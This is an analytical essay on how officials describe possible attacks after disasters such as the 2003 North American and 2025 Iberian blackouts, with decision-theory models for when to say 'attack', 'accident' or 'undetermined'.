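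### Uncertain blame and the wish to retaliate

Saying how sure the government is about the culprit might also make people less eager to retaliate against a country that may be innocent. Jardine, Porter and Shandler (2024) tested this in *Cyberattacks and public opinion* by asking 2,025 Americans to choose between versions of a cyberattack that differed in several respects, including how certain the government was about the culprit. People supported economic, diplomatic or military retaliation less when the government was less certain.

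Uncertainty protected suspected countries more when they were allies of the United States than when they were rivals, and respondents' party loyalties also mattered. People who lacked firm evidence relied on what they already thought of the country. If an official had said in the summer of 1996 that Iran was possibly behind Flight 800, with low confidence, many Americans would probably have ignored the qualifiers.

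*Responding to Uncertainty* (2023), a similar study, compared cyberattacks with physical ones and found that late discovery and uncertain attribution reduced support for retaliation in both, which suggests that the effect isn't limited to cyberattacks. As in the trust experiments, the attacks were hypothetical, and a survey can't reproduce the days after a real attack, when funerals are on television and politicians are competing to sound tough.

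Ryan Shandler, who co-wrote the first study, thinks governments should tell people more about cyberattacks, because people who know little imagine something much worse. Georgia Tech's *Grappling With Uncertainty Amid Cyberattacks* (2024) quotes him as saying, "It's the lack of information that scares them." Schulzke, in *The Politics of Attributing Blame for Cyberattacks and the Costs of Uncertainty*, worries more about the uncertainty itself, which he thinks can stop the public from understanding the threats it faces. Confidence levels could help with that if people hear them.

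### When the headline drops the qualifier

In the experiments, researchers made sure that people read the qualifier. On the first day of a real disaster, most people see a headline or hear the news from someone else, and "likely, with low confidence" may reach them as a plain statement of fact. If so, officials who say how sure they are will cause as much harm as those who guess.

There is good evidence that uncertainty gets lost in news reports. Anne Marthe van der Bles says in the Nuffield Foundation's *Uncertainty about facts can be reported without damaging public trust in news* that estimates with major uncertainties "get reported as absolutes". Her team notes in its paper that news reports, including the BBC's, commonly give the unemployment rate without mentioning any uncertainty. In 2023 the Wall Street Journal revealed that the US Energy Department now thought a laboratory leak was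 the most likely origin of COVID-19. The article explained that the department had low confidence in this judgement, but the headline left that out.

Readers may overlook a qualifier even when a report keeps it. In van der Bles and colleagues' experiments, people who read that unemployment had fallen by "an estimated 116,000" rated the figure as certain as people who read the number alone did. Readers might be more likely to notice "suspected" or "possible" in a report of a bombing, but the researchers didn't test those words.

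Journalists don't seem to lose readers' trust by keeping the qualifier. The BBC printed a full range in the first paragraph of a live story, and readers trusted the journalist as much as before. Gretton and Mastroianni describe two American experiments in which readers found journalists more trustworthy or credible when news articles about cancer research quoted scientists on the limits of their own findings. If reporters drop qualifiers out of habit or for lack of space, officials may be able to persuade some of them to keep the qualifiers in.

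Staying silent about the cause doesn't protect officials from headlines either, as the coverage of the Air India report showed. Someone who wants to blame a pilot or a foreign government can do it with a bare fact as easily as with a judgement given with a level of confidence. But if a newspaper leaves out the level of confidence, it can still present the judgement as the government's view, and the official then has to take it back.

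Officials can word a statement so that its uncertainty is harder to edit out. An editor can turn "probably a bomb" into "a bomb" by cutting one word, but would have to rewrite "we can't yet tell a bomb from a fuel explosion, and we think the explosion is more likely" to remove the doubt. Giving a figure may also help, since the experiments suggest that people notice a range and overlook the word "estimated". But officials shouldn't invent a percentage to get attention. If they have seen only a radar track and floating wreckage, any exact number would overstate what they know.

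## How soon an attack can be ruled out: the blackouts of 2003 and 2025

All four views depend on how quickly investigators can rule out an attack. If they could do it in an afternoon, a government that presumed an attack would frighten people for only a few hours, and one that named no cause wouldn't keep them waiting long. If it takes months, both policies do much more harm. The blackouts of 2003 in North America and 2025 in Spain and Portugal are useful for measuring this delay because officials spoke about a possible attack on the first day of each, and engineers later reconstructed both in detail.

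Officials usually deny an attack with one of three phrases, which they often use interchangeably. "No indication" of an attack means that nobody has noticed a sign of one, such as an explosion or a credible claim of responsibility, so an official can truthfully say it before anyone has looked. "No evidence" should mean that someone has looked and found nothing, so its value depends on where they looked. Officials who say they have "ruled out" an attack are claiming that a search would have found signs of one, or that another explanation accounts for everything that happened.

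An official could truthfully announce "no evidence" of an attack after either a quick check or a thorough search, but the thorough search gives much stronger reason to doubt an attack. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one large blackout in 20 is an attack. If a quick check would detect 30% of attacks and finds nothing, the chance of an attack falls only from 5% to about 3.6%. If a thorough search would detect 95% of attacks and finds nothing, the chance falls below 0.3%.

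### What officials said on 14 August 2003

A few minutes after 4 p.m. on 14 August 2003, a power failure spread across eight US states and Ontario. It cut off about 50 million people, some of them for four days, according to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004). September 11 was less than two years in the past, and officials were soon talking about terrorism. By 6:32 p.m., when PBS NewsHour's *Electricity Blackout Hits Major U.S., Canadian Cities* (2003) appeared, a spokesman for the federal energy regulator had said that it had no indication of terrorism. New York's mayor, Michael Bloomberg, had told CNN he was "100 percent sure" that there was no evidence of it "as of this moment". The White House press secretary also said there was no indication, according to CBS News' *What Went Wrong?*

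Bloomberg was certain only that nobody had evidence of an attack at that hour. He could have been right and still learned of a bomb at seven o'clock, but many listeners probably heard only the certainty. By the next day, at least one newspaper had dropped the caution. Above the Associated Press story *Officials look for cause of power surge*, it printed a line attributing to officials the claim that terrorists hadn't caused the outage. The officials in the story, including President Bush, had said only that they saw no apparent sign of terrorism.

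None of them knew where the failure had started. Bloomberg placed it in northern New York or southern Canada, and a spokeswoman for the state's governor suspected a transmission line from Canada. The head of the grid serving the mid-Atlantic states said it was too early to tell. The next morning Michehl Gent, president of the industry's reliability council, correctly guessed that it had started in the Midwest, "perhaps Ohio".

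Canadian officials were much more specific (Cohen, 2003). The prime minister's spokesman said lightning had struck a power plant on the American side of the Niagara region. The prime minister's office later said there had been a fire at the plant. Then the defence minister, John McCallum, said the fire was at a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, but then called it an "outage" instead. The New York Power Authority replied that its Niagara plant had kept running and that no lightning had struck it. A spokeswoman for Pennsylvania's emergency agency, which had a direct line to all five of the state's nuclear plants, said there wasn't "even a trash can fire".

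The Canadians were right that the blackout was an accident, so they did not make a false accident report. But their three explanations were premature attributions, and all were wrong. The third could also have frightened people living near a nuclear plant. The Americans who blamed a line from Canada were also wrong, though they said it was only a possible cause.

The statements about terrorism are easier to defend, at least for bombs. In late July, American and Canadian agencies had warned energy companies that al-Qaeda might use explosives that summer against oil facilities, power plants or nuclear plants on the US east coast. Workers would notice an explosion at a power plant and report it within minutes, so by early evening the absence of such reports was good evidence that no such attack had happened.

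On the evening of the 2003 blackout, officials in New York and Washington had no indication of an attack, but this was very weak evidence against a computer attack. At 2:14 p.m., nearly two hours before the blackout, the software that alerted operators to faults had stopped working properly at FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility. The operators didn't realise this until 3:42, and in the meantime high-voltage lines were failing without setting off an alarm. An intruder who wanted to keep a control room from noticing faults would have targeted that software. If an intruder had done so, the officials would still have had no sign of it that evening.

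### What the task force checked

President Bush and Canada's prime minister, Jean Chrétien, set up the joint task force the day after the blackout. It published an interim report in November 2003 and a final one in April 2004. Its security working group, which drew on the police and intelligence services of both countries, looked for signs that someone had caused the blackout on purpose.

On 18 August the newspaper Al-Hayat published a statement, supposedly from al-Qaeda, claiming that its fighters had hit two main power plants on Osama bin Laden's orders. It did not describe the method. The FBI's head of counterterrorism, Larry Mefford, told Congress on 4 September that the claim appeared to be "no more than wishful thinking" and that the bureau could not confirm that the group named in it existed. He added that the FBI had so far found no evidence of terrorism or other criminal activity.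 The only physical damage to power lines had come from natural events.

A computer worm was a more plausible possible cause. One called Blaster had begun spreading across the internet three days before the blackout. In January, another worm, Slammer, had knocked out monitoring computers at an idle FirstEnergy nuclear plant. The working group relied on a study comparing Blaster's spread with the blackout, and concluded that worms and viruses had not significantly affected the power companies.

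The task force could also explain in detail how the blackout had happened without an attack. At 12:40 p.m. an engineer at the Midwest grid operator switched off the automatic trigger on a program that estimates the state of the grid, so that he could correct an error. He fixed it, went to lunch at 1:30 and forgot to switch the trigger back on. FirstEnergy's alarms failed at 2:14. Because of these failures, operators in two control rooms had poor information about the grid as it lost lines. The task force blamed the industry, too, for not keeping trees away from power lines and for not training operators well enough.

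But the working group had not searched very far. It interviewed people at seven companies and organisations, and decided it didn't need the logs from routers, firewalls and intrusion detection systems, where a hacker would have been most likely to leave traces. The sequence of failures also couldn't explain why the alarm software had stopped working. The group relied on the software's vendor for that explanation, and described the failure as "not linked to malicious activity".

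In its final report, the group said it had enough certainty to exclude a malicious computer attack as a cause, but a few pages later it said that such an attack "cannot be ruled out entirely". I think it meant that an attack was too unlikely to be worth more searching, which was reasonable. The group had ruled out an attack mainly by explaining the blackout without one, so the missing logs mattered less than they would have if nobody had known how the blackout spread.

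### What officials said on 28 and 29 April 2025

At 12:33 p.m. on 28 April 2025, Spain's grid lost about 15 gigawatts of generation in five seconds, around 60% of what the country was using, and the whole Iberian peninsula lost power. That afternoon the president of Andalusia, Juan Manuel Moreno, said everything pointed to a cyberattack and nothing else could cause a blackout of this size. Finch (2025), in *‘A blackout of this magnitude can only be caused by a cyberattack’*, noted that Moreno relied on data from Andalusia's own cybersecurity centre and had no support from the national agencies. According to El Cronista, Moreno also said the theory was still being evaluated.

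The report of an attack was false, and the reasoning behind it was poor even at the time. The 2003 blackout, which involved no attacker, had cut off more than twice as much power as Spain was using on the day of its 2025 blackout. The size of the Spanish blackout was, if anything, a reason to doubt an attack. Hackers had cut off electricity in Ukraine in 2015 and 2016, but only in limited areas. Lukasz Olejnik, a security researcher at King's College London, said an attack on the Iberian scale would be extremely difficult to organise.

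Other officials were more careful. Portugal's cybersecurity centre said there was no evidence "so far" of a cyberattack, and its Spanish counterpart said only that it was investigating. António Costa, president of the European Council, and Teresa Ribera, a vice-president of the European Commission, saw no evidence of foul play, according to Reversemode's *Spain's blackout*, a security researcher's analysis. None of them could have seen much evidence of any kind within a few hours, so their statements were true but gave the public little information.

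In 2025, news agencies reported that a "rare atmospheric phenomenon" had caused the blackout, much as Canadian officials had blamed lightning in 2003. The agencies cited Portugal's grid operator, REN, which later said they had wrongly attributed the statement to it, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2025).

Spain's prime minister, Pedro Sánchez, first spoke at about 6 p.m. He said he had no conclusive information about the cause and that it was better not to speculate, but that the government was not ruling out any hypothesis (La Moncloa's *Declaración del Presidente del Gobierno tras la reunión extraordinaria* (2025), the official transcript). He said much the same that night.

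The next day Red Eléctrica, which runs Spain's high-voltage grid, went further. After working with the intelligence service and the agency that protects critical infrastructure, it "definitively" excluded a cyberattack, according to Ara's *Red Eléctrica rules out a cyberattack*. But Clark and Weise (2025), in *Spanish grid operator rules out cyberattack for causing blackout*, quote its head of operations, Eduardo Prieto, as ruling out only an incident at the company's own control centre, on the basis of the analyses "so far". He called the conclusions preliminary, and they did not cover the hundreds of power stations, wind farms and solar plants that other companies ran.

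Sánchez raised that gap a few hours later. In La Moncloa's *Comparecencia del Presidente del Gobierno* (2025), he welcomed the company's finding, which he said he had learned from the media, but wanted investigators to check the generators too. When a reporter asked whether he still hadn't excluded a cyberattack, he replied that he was neither ruling it out nor pointing to it.

This was a fair description of the evidence, but Sánchez was less careful on other points. He called the claim that terrorists had caused the blackout a hoax, though his stated reason was that there was no "conclusive" proof, which suggests that weaker evidence might exist. He also said that too much renewable energy had not been the problem, and that anyone who blamed a shortage of nuclear power was either lying or ignorant. He thus ruled out the two explanations that would have embarrassed a government committed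 to renewables and to closing nuclear plants.

While he was speaking, news broke that Spain's High Court was investigating whether the blackout was computer sabotage. The judge gave Red Eléctrica and the National Cryptologic Centre, the country's cybersecurity agency, ten days to report on the cause. A court can open such an inquiry on suspicion alone, and Sánchez called it normal in a democracy. But as with the FBI's role in investigating an American crash, people could easily take it as a sign that the authorities had found evidence of sabotage.

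### Seven weeks for the computers, eleven months for the cause

On 14 May the energy minister, Sara Aagesen, told parliament that Red Eléctrica had not suffered a cyberattack, and that the failure had begun in the provinces of Granada, Badajoz and Seville (Ara's *Granada, Badajoz, and Seville* (2025)). This did not rule out an attack on the generators, which Sánchez had wanted checked. On 30 May the security researcher behind the Reversemode blog reported finding hundreds of control systems at Spanish renewable energy plants exposed to the internet, some with default passwords. Together they represented hundreds of megawatts. He had thought a coordinated attack on many generators "extremely unlikely" and now called it "unlikely but feasible".

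Aagesen presented the results on 17 June, seven weeks after the blackout. According to La Moncloa's *Consejo de Ministros* (2025), more than 75 people in six teams had spent over 1,200 hours examining 133 gigabytes of data and more than 1,000 internet addresses. They had visited 14 companies and checked Red Eléctrica, the control centres that manage groups of plants, and the plants themselves. They found no evidence at any of these levels that a cyber incident had caused the blackout, but they did find weak or badly configured security.

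This was a far better search than the one in 2003, so "no evidence" now meant a lot. But the teams examined only the period from 20 to 28 April, and the hackers who cut power in Ukraine in 2015 had been inside the companies' networks for months. Aagesen also said of the inquiry as a whole that some information reached her investigators incomplete or contradictory, and some never arrived. The Associated Press' *España afirma que apagón se debió a factores técnicos, no a ciberataque* reported that she had completely dismissed a cyberattack, which was stronger than what she had said.

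The government's report also explained, without involving an attacker, most of what had happened. Power plants help keep a grid's voltage within the required limits by absorbing what engineers call reactive power. On the evening before the blackout, one of the ten plants that Red Eléctrica had booked for this job dropped out, and the company did not replace it for the middle of the next day. When the voltage rose too high, generators disconnected automatically to prevent damage. They then stopped absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rose further and more generators disconnected.

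ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, ran a separate inquiry with a panel of 49 experts, led by an Austrian and a Hungarian whose grids the blackout hadn't affected (ENTSO-E, *28 April 2025 Blackout*). When the panel published a factual report in October 2025, the association's chairman, Damian Cortinas, said nothing in its findings had indicated a cyberattack (Insurance Journal, 2025). The final report followed on 20 March 2026, almost eleven months after the blackout. Cortinas told reporters that there was "no single cause" (Maturana and Blackburn, 2026, *'Perfect storm of multiple factors' behind 2025 Iberia power blackout, experts say*). The panel listed oscillations on the grid, poor control of voltage and reactive power, and generators that disconnected in quick succession, among other factors.

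WattClarity's *Final Report released ‘Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal’* (2026) quotes the panel as saying that it was still missing data on generators that disconnected before the blackout. These are the generators an attacker would have had to tamper with. The gap would be worrying if the disconnections were unexplained, but the panel could see the voltage rising, and generators are designed to disconnect when the voltage is too high.

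In the first days, a blackout with many causes is harder to distinguish from an attack than one caused by a single broken part. In Spain, Prieto had no burnt transformer to show on television. Investigators there searched for a cyberattack and ruled it out nine months before the final report on the cause. In 2003, investigators had relied more on their explanation of the blackout than on a search for an attack. The table gives the date each phrase was first used and the date when the evidence could support it.

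| Phrase | First use | When the evidence was good enough |
|---|---|---|
| No indication, 2003 | 14 August, within two and a half hours | The same evening for a bomb, but not for a computer attack |
| No evidence, 2003 | 14 August, within two and a half hours | 4 September, after three weeks of FBI inquiries |
| Ruled out, 2003 | April 2004, with a reservation | April 2004, because the task force could explain the blackout without an attack |
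| No evidence, 2025 | 28 April, in the afternoon | 17 June |
| Ruled out at Red Eléctrica, 2025 | 29 April | Provisionally on 29 April, and firmly by 17 June |
| Ruled out everywhere, 2025 | 17 June, in press reports | 20 March 2026, apart from the missing data |

### American Airlines Flight 587

Investigators can sometimes form a sound opinion much faster. On 12 November 2001, two months after September 11, an American Airlines Airbus A300 crashed in Queens, New York, soon after taking off from Kennedy Airport. The crash killed all 260 people on board and five on the ground. The authorities closed the area's airports, and many witnesses said they had seen fire or an explosion before the plane hit the ground. Yet the NTSB's chairman, Marion Blakey, said the same day that the information so far pointed to an accident.

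She had more evidence than the investigators of Flight 800, who had to wait for divers, because the wreckage lay in a city neighbourhood and the shallow water of Jamaica Bay. Searchers soon found the tail fin in the bay, well away from the rest of the aircraft, and recovered the cockpit voice recorder on the first day. A tail that comes off in one piece looks more like a structural failure than a bomb, but it isn't proof. The NTSB continued to lead the investigation and in 2004 determined that the co-pilot had broken off the fin with excessive rudder movements after the aircraft hit another jet's wake.

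Blakey's phrase "apparently an accident" was a provisional judgement, and it was better than "no evidence of terrorism" because with it she told people which explanation the evidence favoured. Like the blackout of 2003, the crash attracted a doubtful claim. A prisoner linked to al-Qaeda told interrogators in 2002 that a shoe bomber had brought the aircraft down, but by then investigators had physical evidence to weigh against his claim.

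### Whether being right is a defence

Almost everyone who played down an attack in these three cases was right, perhaps for good reason. Most large blackouts come from equipment failures, weather or human mistakes, and in 2003 there was no publicly confirmed case of hackers cutting off electricity anywhere. Within minutes, an experienced official could sensibly have said that an attack was unlikely, and why. Nobody in New York or Washington put it that way on the first evening. They said there was no evidence of an attack, and listeners could reasonably suppose that somebody had been looking for it.

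Tommy Thompson had little more to go on than Bloomberg when he said there was no evidence of terrorism in the first anthrax case of 2001, and he was wrong. Judging them by the result would credit Bloomberg and blame Thompson, though both were describing what they had at the time. It is fairer to ask whether an attack would have changed what each man said. Bloomberg would probably have said something different after a bombing at a power plant, because he would have heard about it, but he would have said the same thing if hackers had disabled FirstEnergy's alarms.

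The same test applies to Moreno. If hackers had caused the Spanish blackout, he would have looked far-sighted, but he would still have been inferring an attack from the blackout's size. Nobody would want other regional presidents to copy him. Likewise, the Canadians who blamed lightning for the 2003 blackout deserve little credit for being right that it was an accident.

In the officials' defence, their statements were mostly true when they made them, and phrases like "as of this moment" left room for a correction. The reassurance was also useful, because millions of people had to get home without trains or traffic lights, and a rumour of terrorism could have caused a panic. But people were reassured because they thought the officials knew more than they did, so they would have lost trust in the officials if the cause had turned out to be an attack.

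Red Eléctrica had a better basis for its denial, because it had checked its systems with the intelligence service before speaking. It had no obvious motive to rule out a cyberattack, which would have given it an excuse. It did have a motive to rule out its own mistakes, and according to El País, as quoted by Carbon Brief, the company also ruled out human error in the same preliminary findings. Seven weeks later the government blamed the blackout partly on the company's bad planning.

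In 2003, officials could have reassured the public about as well by saying what they had checked, and they would not have had to retract any of it, whatever investigators found in Ohio. They might have said that no power plant had reported an explosion, that police knew of no credible claim of responsibility, and that nobody had yet examined the computers that run the grid.

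## How the two errors weigh against each other

An official who has judged the evidence correctly still has to decide how much is enough to call a disaster an attack or an accident, and that depends on how much harm each mistake would do. People who would presume an attack and people who would presume an accident disagree mainly about those harms. Arithmetic can turn an opinion about the harms into a rule about what to say, but it can't settle which harm is greater. The numbers below are illustrative, not estimates for a real disaster.

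### If officials can say only "attack" or "accident"

Let *p* be the probability that the event was an attack, given what officials know so far. Let *F* be the cost of a false attack report and *M* the cost of a false accident report, in the same units, and suppose that a correct statement costs nothing. An official who says "attack" will be wrong with probability 1 − *p*, so on average that statement costs (1 − *p*)*F*. An official who says "accident" will be wrong with probability *p*, at an average cost of *pM*. "Attack" is therefore the cheaper statement when

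(1 − *p*)*F* < *pM*

Multiplying out the left side gives *F* − *pF* < *pM*. Adding *pF* to both sides gives *F* < *p*(*F* + *M*), and dividing by *F* + *M* gives the threshold:

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

If a false attack report does 100 units of harm and a false accident report does 300, the threshold for saying "attack" is a probability of 100/400, or 25%. When the probability of an attack is 10%, saying "attack" does 90 units of harm on average and saying "accident" does 30. When it is 40%, the averages are 60 and 120. At exactly 25%, either statement does 75 units of harm on average.

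The threshold depends only on the ratio of *F* to *M*. Two people can therefore agree on a threshold without agreeing on how bad it is to ruin a reputation or lose a flight recorder, as long as they agree on how many false attack reports they would accept to avoid one false accident report. Accepting three gives a threshold of 25%, and accepting nine gives 10%. Someone who thinks a false attack report is four times as bad as a false accident report has a threshold of 80%, which is close to presuming an accident.

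*The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) describes a rule that the physicians Pauker and Kassirer worked out for treating a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain. The doctor should treat if the probability of disease is above 1/(1 + *B*/*H*), where *B* is the net benefit of treating someone who has the disease and *H* is the net harm of treating someone who doesn't. This is the same threshold as the one above, with *B* in place of *M* and *H* in place of *F*. The threshold varies a lot between diseases. According to *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine*, doctors may treat malaria when it isn't very probable, because it can kill quickly, but want to be nearly certain of cancer before they start chemotherapy.

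A doctor can prescribe malaria tablets at a 30% chance of malaria without claiming that the patient has it, but an official who says "attack" at a 30% chance of an attack is making a claim they think is probably false. That would be a premature attribution even if saying "attack" were expected to do less harm than saying "accident". The expected-harm formula is therefore a better guide to what officials should do than to what they should say, unless they can say something other than "attack" or "accident".

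### Why better evidence doesn't remove the choice

Engineers and psychologists have studied this trade-off using signal detection theory, which was first developed for electronic signals. In *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions*, Swets, Dawes and Monahan (2000) apply it to questions such as whether a patient has cancer, whether a suitcase contains explosives and whether an approaching plane is going to attack a ship. They treat the evidence as a score, such as eye pressure in a test for glaucoma. Patients with glaucoma usually have higher pressure than healthy ones, but the two groups overlap, so any cut-off will miss some sick patients or alarm some healthy ones, and often both.

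Moving the cut-off reduces one kind of mistake but increases the other. In an example from Swets and colleagues, a radiologist who orders more tests whenever the probability of breast cancer is above 5% finds 80 of every 100 cancers and wrongly alarms 20 of every 100 healthy women. Lowering the cut-off to 2% finds 95 of the cancers but alarms 50 of the healthy women. The radiologist can reduce both mistakes only by getting better evidence, and even then the results for healthy women and women with cancer usually overlap. CREATE (2022), a research centre at the University of Southern California, says the same of algorithms that pick out airline passengers for extra screening. However accurate the algorithms are, some harmless people will score as high as some dangerous ones.

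Attacks and accidents are hardest to tell apart in the first hours after a disaster. An airliner that breaks up without warning may have carried a bomb or had explosive vapour in its fuel tank, and the radar track looks much the same in both cases.

### Adding "undetermined"

Suppose that officials can also say "undetermined", and that this does harm of 20 whatever the cause turns out to be, because people are anxious, rumours spread and some precautions come late. The expected harm from saying "accident" is 300*p*, which is less than 20 when *p* is below 20/300, or about 7%. The expected harm from saying "attack" is 100(1 − *p*), which is less than 20 when *p* is above 80%. Between about 7% and 80%, officials should say "undetermined". The 30% case, which was awkward with only two labels, falls well inside this range.

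Computer scientists call a version of this Chow's rule. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues, 2020) describes programs that may decline to classify a case, which is useful in medical diagnosis and product inspection. If the penalty is 1 for every mistake and 0.2 for declining, the program should classify a case only when its answer has more than an 80% chance of being right.

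The middle band is not centered on 50% because the two mistakes do different amounts of harm. It would move lower still if saying "undetermined" did more harm after an attack than after an accident, which is likely, since people who have not been warned may be in danger. If that harm were 40 after an attack and 10 after an accident, officials should say "undetermined" when the probability of an attack is between about 4% and 69%.

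Silence also becomes more expensive with time. Airlines need to know whether to ground their aircraft, families want an answer, and people start to suspect that officials are hiding something. Let *U* be the cost of saying "undetermined". The lower end of the band is *U*/*M* and the upper end is 1 − *U*/*F*. As *U* rises, the ends move towards each other, and they meet when

*U* = *FM* / (*F* + *M*)

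With the same costs as before, the band closes when silence costs 30,000/400, or 75. Its ends meet at 25%, the threshold for two labels, where "attack" and "accident" also cost 75 each. If silence costs 20 on the first day and 5 more each day after that, the band closes on the twelfth day.

| Illustrative cost of "undetermined" | Say "accident" below | Say "attack" above |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 7% | 80% |
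| 35 | 12% | 65% |
| 50 | 17% | 50% |
| 65 | 22% | 35% |
| 75 | 25% | 25% |

People seem to adjust in a similar way without anyone telling them to. *Incorporation of a Cost of Deliberation Time in Perceptual Decision Making* (Kira, Zylberberg and Shadlen, 2025) describes an experiment in which four volunteers judged which way a cloud of dots was moving. Halfway through, the experimenters secretly began cancelling a few trials in which the volunteer had taken too long. The volunteers then answered faster and made more mistakes. By the paper's estimate, they required less evidence the longer a trial went on, and this decline became steeper after the cancellations began. An experiment on four people judging dots can't tell us much about how a transport minister makes decisions, but it does suggest that time pressure can lower people's standards of evidence without their noticing.

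The narrowing band also shows a weakness in the model. On the twelfth day, by this arithmetic, an official who put the chance of an attack at 30% should announce one, even though the evidence had not changed. In practice the official could do something less harmful, such as releasing more facts to limit the harm from silence about the cause.

### What waiting is worth

Saying "undetermined" makes sense mainly because officials expect to learn more. Economists call the gain from this kind of delay quasi-option value, an idea that Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, introduced in 1974. OECD's *Quasi-option value* explains it with a forest that a government could clear for farming. The government knows the value of the crops but not of the forest. If it clears the forest now, it can't undo the decision, but if it waits, it can learn more and still clear the forest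 later. Delay has this value only if the decision-maker is uncertain, could do something irreversible and can learn by waiting.

All three conditions usually hold after a disaster. An official who says "undetermined" today can still say "attack" tomorrow, while a government that bombs a suspected sponsor can't undo it. But waiting helps only if the official can learn something. At a 10% chance of an attack, the average loss is 30 from saying "accident" and 20 from saying "undetermined", so waiting reduces the loss by 10 if investigators then find the cause. If they learn nothing, the official faces the same choice as before, and saying "accident" then adds 30 to the 20 already lost, for a total of 50.

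Waiting can also do damage. The OECD gives the example of climate policy, where a government that postpones action avoids spending money it couldn't recover but lets the warming continue. After a crash, evidence disappears while officials wait, but they can protect much of it without announcing anything, which makes waiting less harmful.

### Acting on less evidence than it takes to speak

Suppose that guarding the evidence as if the site were a crime scene causes a loss of 5 if there was no crime, and prevents a loss of 300 if there was. Guarding is worthwhile when 300*p* is greater than 5(1 − *p*), or when *p* is above 5/305, about 1.6%. At a 5% chance of an attack, an official with the earlier losses should say "accident" while guarding the evidence.

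Guarding wreckage unnecessarily does far less harm than falsely telling the country that it has been attacked, so it requires less certainty that there was an attack. Swets and colleagues note that a diagnosis can be a choice between acting and not acting, instead of between the presence and absence of a condition, and that a set of graded actions may need several thresholds. Suppose tighter airport security does 30 units of harm if there was no attack and prevents 300 if there was. It is then worth imposing when the probability of an attack is above 9%. A retaliatory strike that does 10,000 units of harm if the target is innocent and prevents 300 if it is guilty is worth carrying out only when the probability of guilt is above 97%.

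This also affects how thoroughly investigators should search. In the invented blackout example, a quick check that found nothing left a 3.6% chance of an attack. That is above the 1.6% threshold, so the power companies should keep their computer logs. A thorough search that found nothing lowered the chance below 0.3%, so they could safely delete the logs.

Guarding the evidence may also change what officials should say. Part of *M* is the harm from losing evidence, and part is the harm from leaving people unwarned. If guarding removes 200 of the 300 units, a false accident report now does only 100 units of harm, the same as a false attack report, and the two-label threshold rises from 25% to 50%. Officials who have quietly taken precautions therefore have less reason to announce an attack. Guarding is still worthwhile when the probability of an attack is above 5/205, or 2.4%.

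However, the public can often see what officials are doing and may draw its own conclusions, as it did on hearing that the FBI might take over the EgyptAir inquiry. If a visible police cordon had a one in five chance of doing as much harm as a false attack report, the expected harm of guarding the evidence after an accident would rise from 5 to 25. With the full 300 at stake, the threshold for guarding the evidence would be about 8%. That is far below the threshold for saying "attack", but high enough that officials should explain what the cordon means.

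### What a claim of responsibility adds

Officials can use Bayes' rule to update *p* as evidence comes in. Suppose that 10% of disasters of a certain kind are attacks, and that someone claims responsibility after 40% of attacks and 20% of accidents. Out of 1,000 such disasters, 100 are attacks, and 40 of those bring a claim. The other 900 are accidents, and 180 of those bring a claim. Of the 220 disasters with a claim, 40, or about 18%, are attacks.

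A claim like this should nearly double the official's estimate of the chance of an attack, but an accident is still much more likely. This surprises people because they notice that claims are more common after attacks but forget that accidents are more common overall. People claimed responsibility for both Flight 800 and the 2003 blackout, which were accidents. The absence of a claim should change the estimate even less, because some attackers, like the poisoners in The Dalles, never claim responsibility. Of the 780 disasters without a claim, 60 were attacks, so the chance of an attack falls only from 10% to about 8%.

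The same calculation works with odds. A 10% chance means odds of one to nine, and doubling them gives two to nine, which is again 18%. The number that multiplies the odds is the likelihood ratio, meaning how many times more probable the evidence is after an attack than after an accident. Swets and colleagues give a formula for the ratio an official should require before saying "attack", which here is the odds against an attack multiplied by *F*/*M*. That is nine times one third, or three, so a claim with a ratio of two is not enough for an official who must choose between "attack" and "accident". If the official could also say "undetermined", with a penalty of 20, saying "attack" would require a ratio of 36.

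Explosive residue on the wreckage might have a ratio that high if investigators could exclude contamination, and so might a claim of responsibility that included a detail only the bomber could know. An anonymous phone call wouldn't, and several calls may be no stronger evidence than one. Swets and colleagues warn that counting the same information twice artificially doubles its effect. If two newspapers cite the same unnamed official and a reader treats them as separate sources, each with a ratio of two, the reader's estimate rises from 10% to 31%. That is above the two-label threshold of 25%, although both reports come from one person.

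### Where the model fails

Nobody knows the costs well enough to calculate a threshold for a real disaster. If *F* could be anywhere from 50 to 200 and *M* from 150 to 600, the two-label threshold could be anywhere from 8% to 57%. The probability is uncertain too. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) objects to Chow's rule because it requires exact probabilities, which are impossible to know in practice, and costs, which people usually don't know. Doctors have the same difficulty after decades of trying. *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* reports no consensus on how to measure a doctor's threshold, which varies with the patient's condition and with how the doctor and patient weigh the risks.

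The formula also adds up harms to different people. A false attack report may hurt a foreign country, a religious minority or a baker in Pamplona, while a false accident report may hurt next week's passengers. If an official thinks foreigners bear 90 of the 100 units in *F* but ignores that harm, the threshold falls from 25% to 3%, and nobody can tell from the calculation that those people were left out.

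Officials' own interests can also shift their thresholds. A minister might expect to be sacked for missing an attack but forgiven for a false alarm. If the minister therefore weighs a false accident report at 1,900 instead of 300, the threshold falls to 5%. A government that depends on tourism might weigh a false attack report at 2,700, which raises its threshold to 90%. Either could reach a convenient conclusion without lying about the evidence. Herzog (2016), in *Misses vs. False Alarms in High-Stakes Decisions*, writes that decision makers in health care are often unable or reluctant to reveal their trade-off, or are unaware of it, and that it is often unclear whether the trade-off matches the values of the people affected.

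Timing is just as easy to rationalise. Since the 1940s, statisticians have studied when to stop gathering evidence and decide. Fudenberg, Strack and Strzalecki (2015), in *Stochastic Choice and Optimal Sequential Sampling*, proved that almost any stopping rule is optimal under some assumption about how the harm from waiting changes over time. A government can therefore defend speaking too soon by saying that silence was becoming increasingly harmful, or defend waiting a year by saying that the delay did little harm. Outsiders can test such claims only if the government stated beforehand how harmful it thought waiting would be.

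Retaliation is the hardest harm to quantify. Suppose a war does a million units of harm. If a false attack report has a one in 10,000 chance of starting one, that adds 100 to *F* and raises the two-label threshold from 25% to 40%. If the chance is one in 100, it adds 10,000 and the threshold becomes 97%. Nobody could have said in the summer of 1996 which chance was closer to the truth for a false report that Iran had destroyed Flight 800. People also disagree about whether retaliation against a guilty state is a harm or a benefit, and a government that wants to strike will count it as a benefit.

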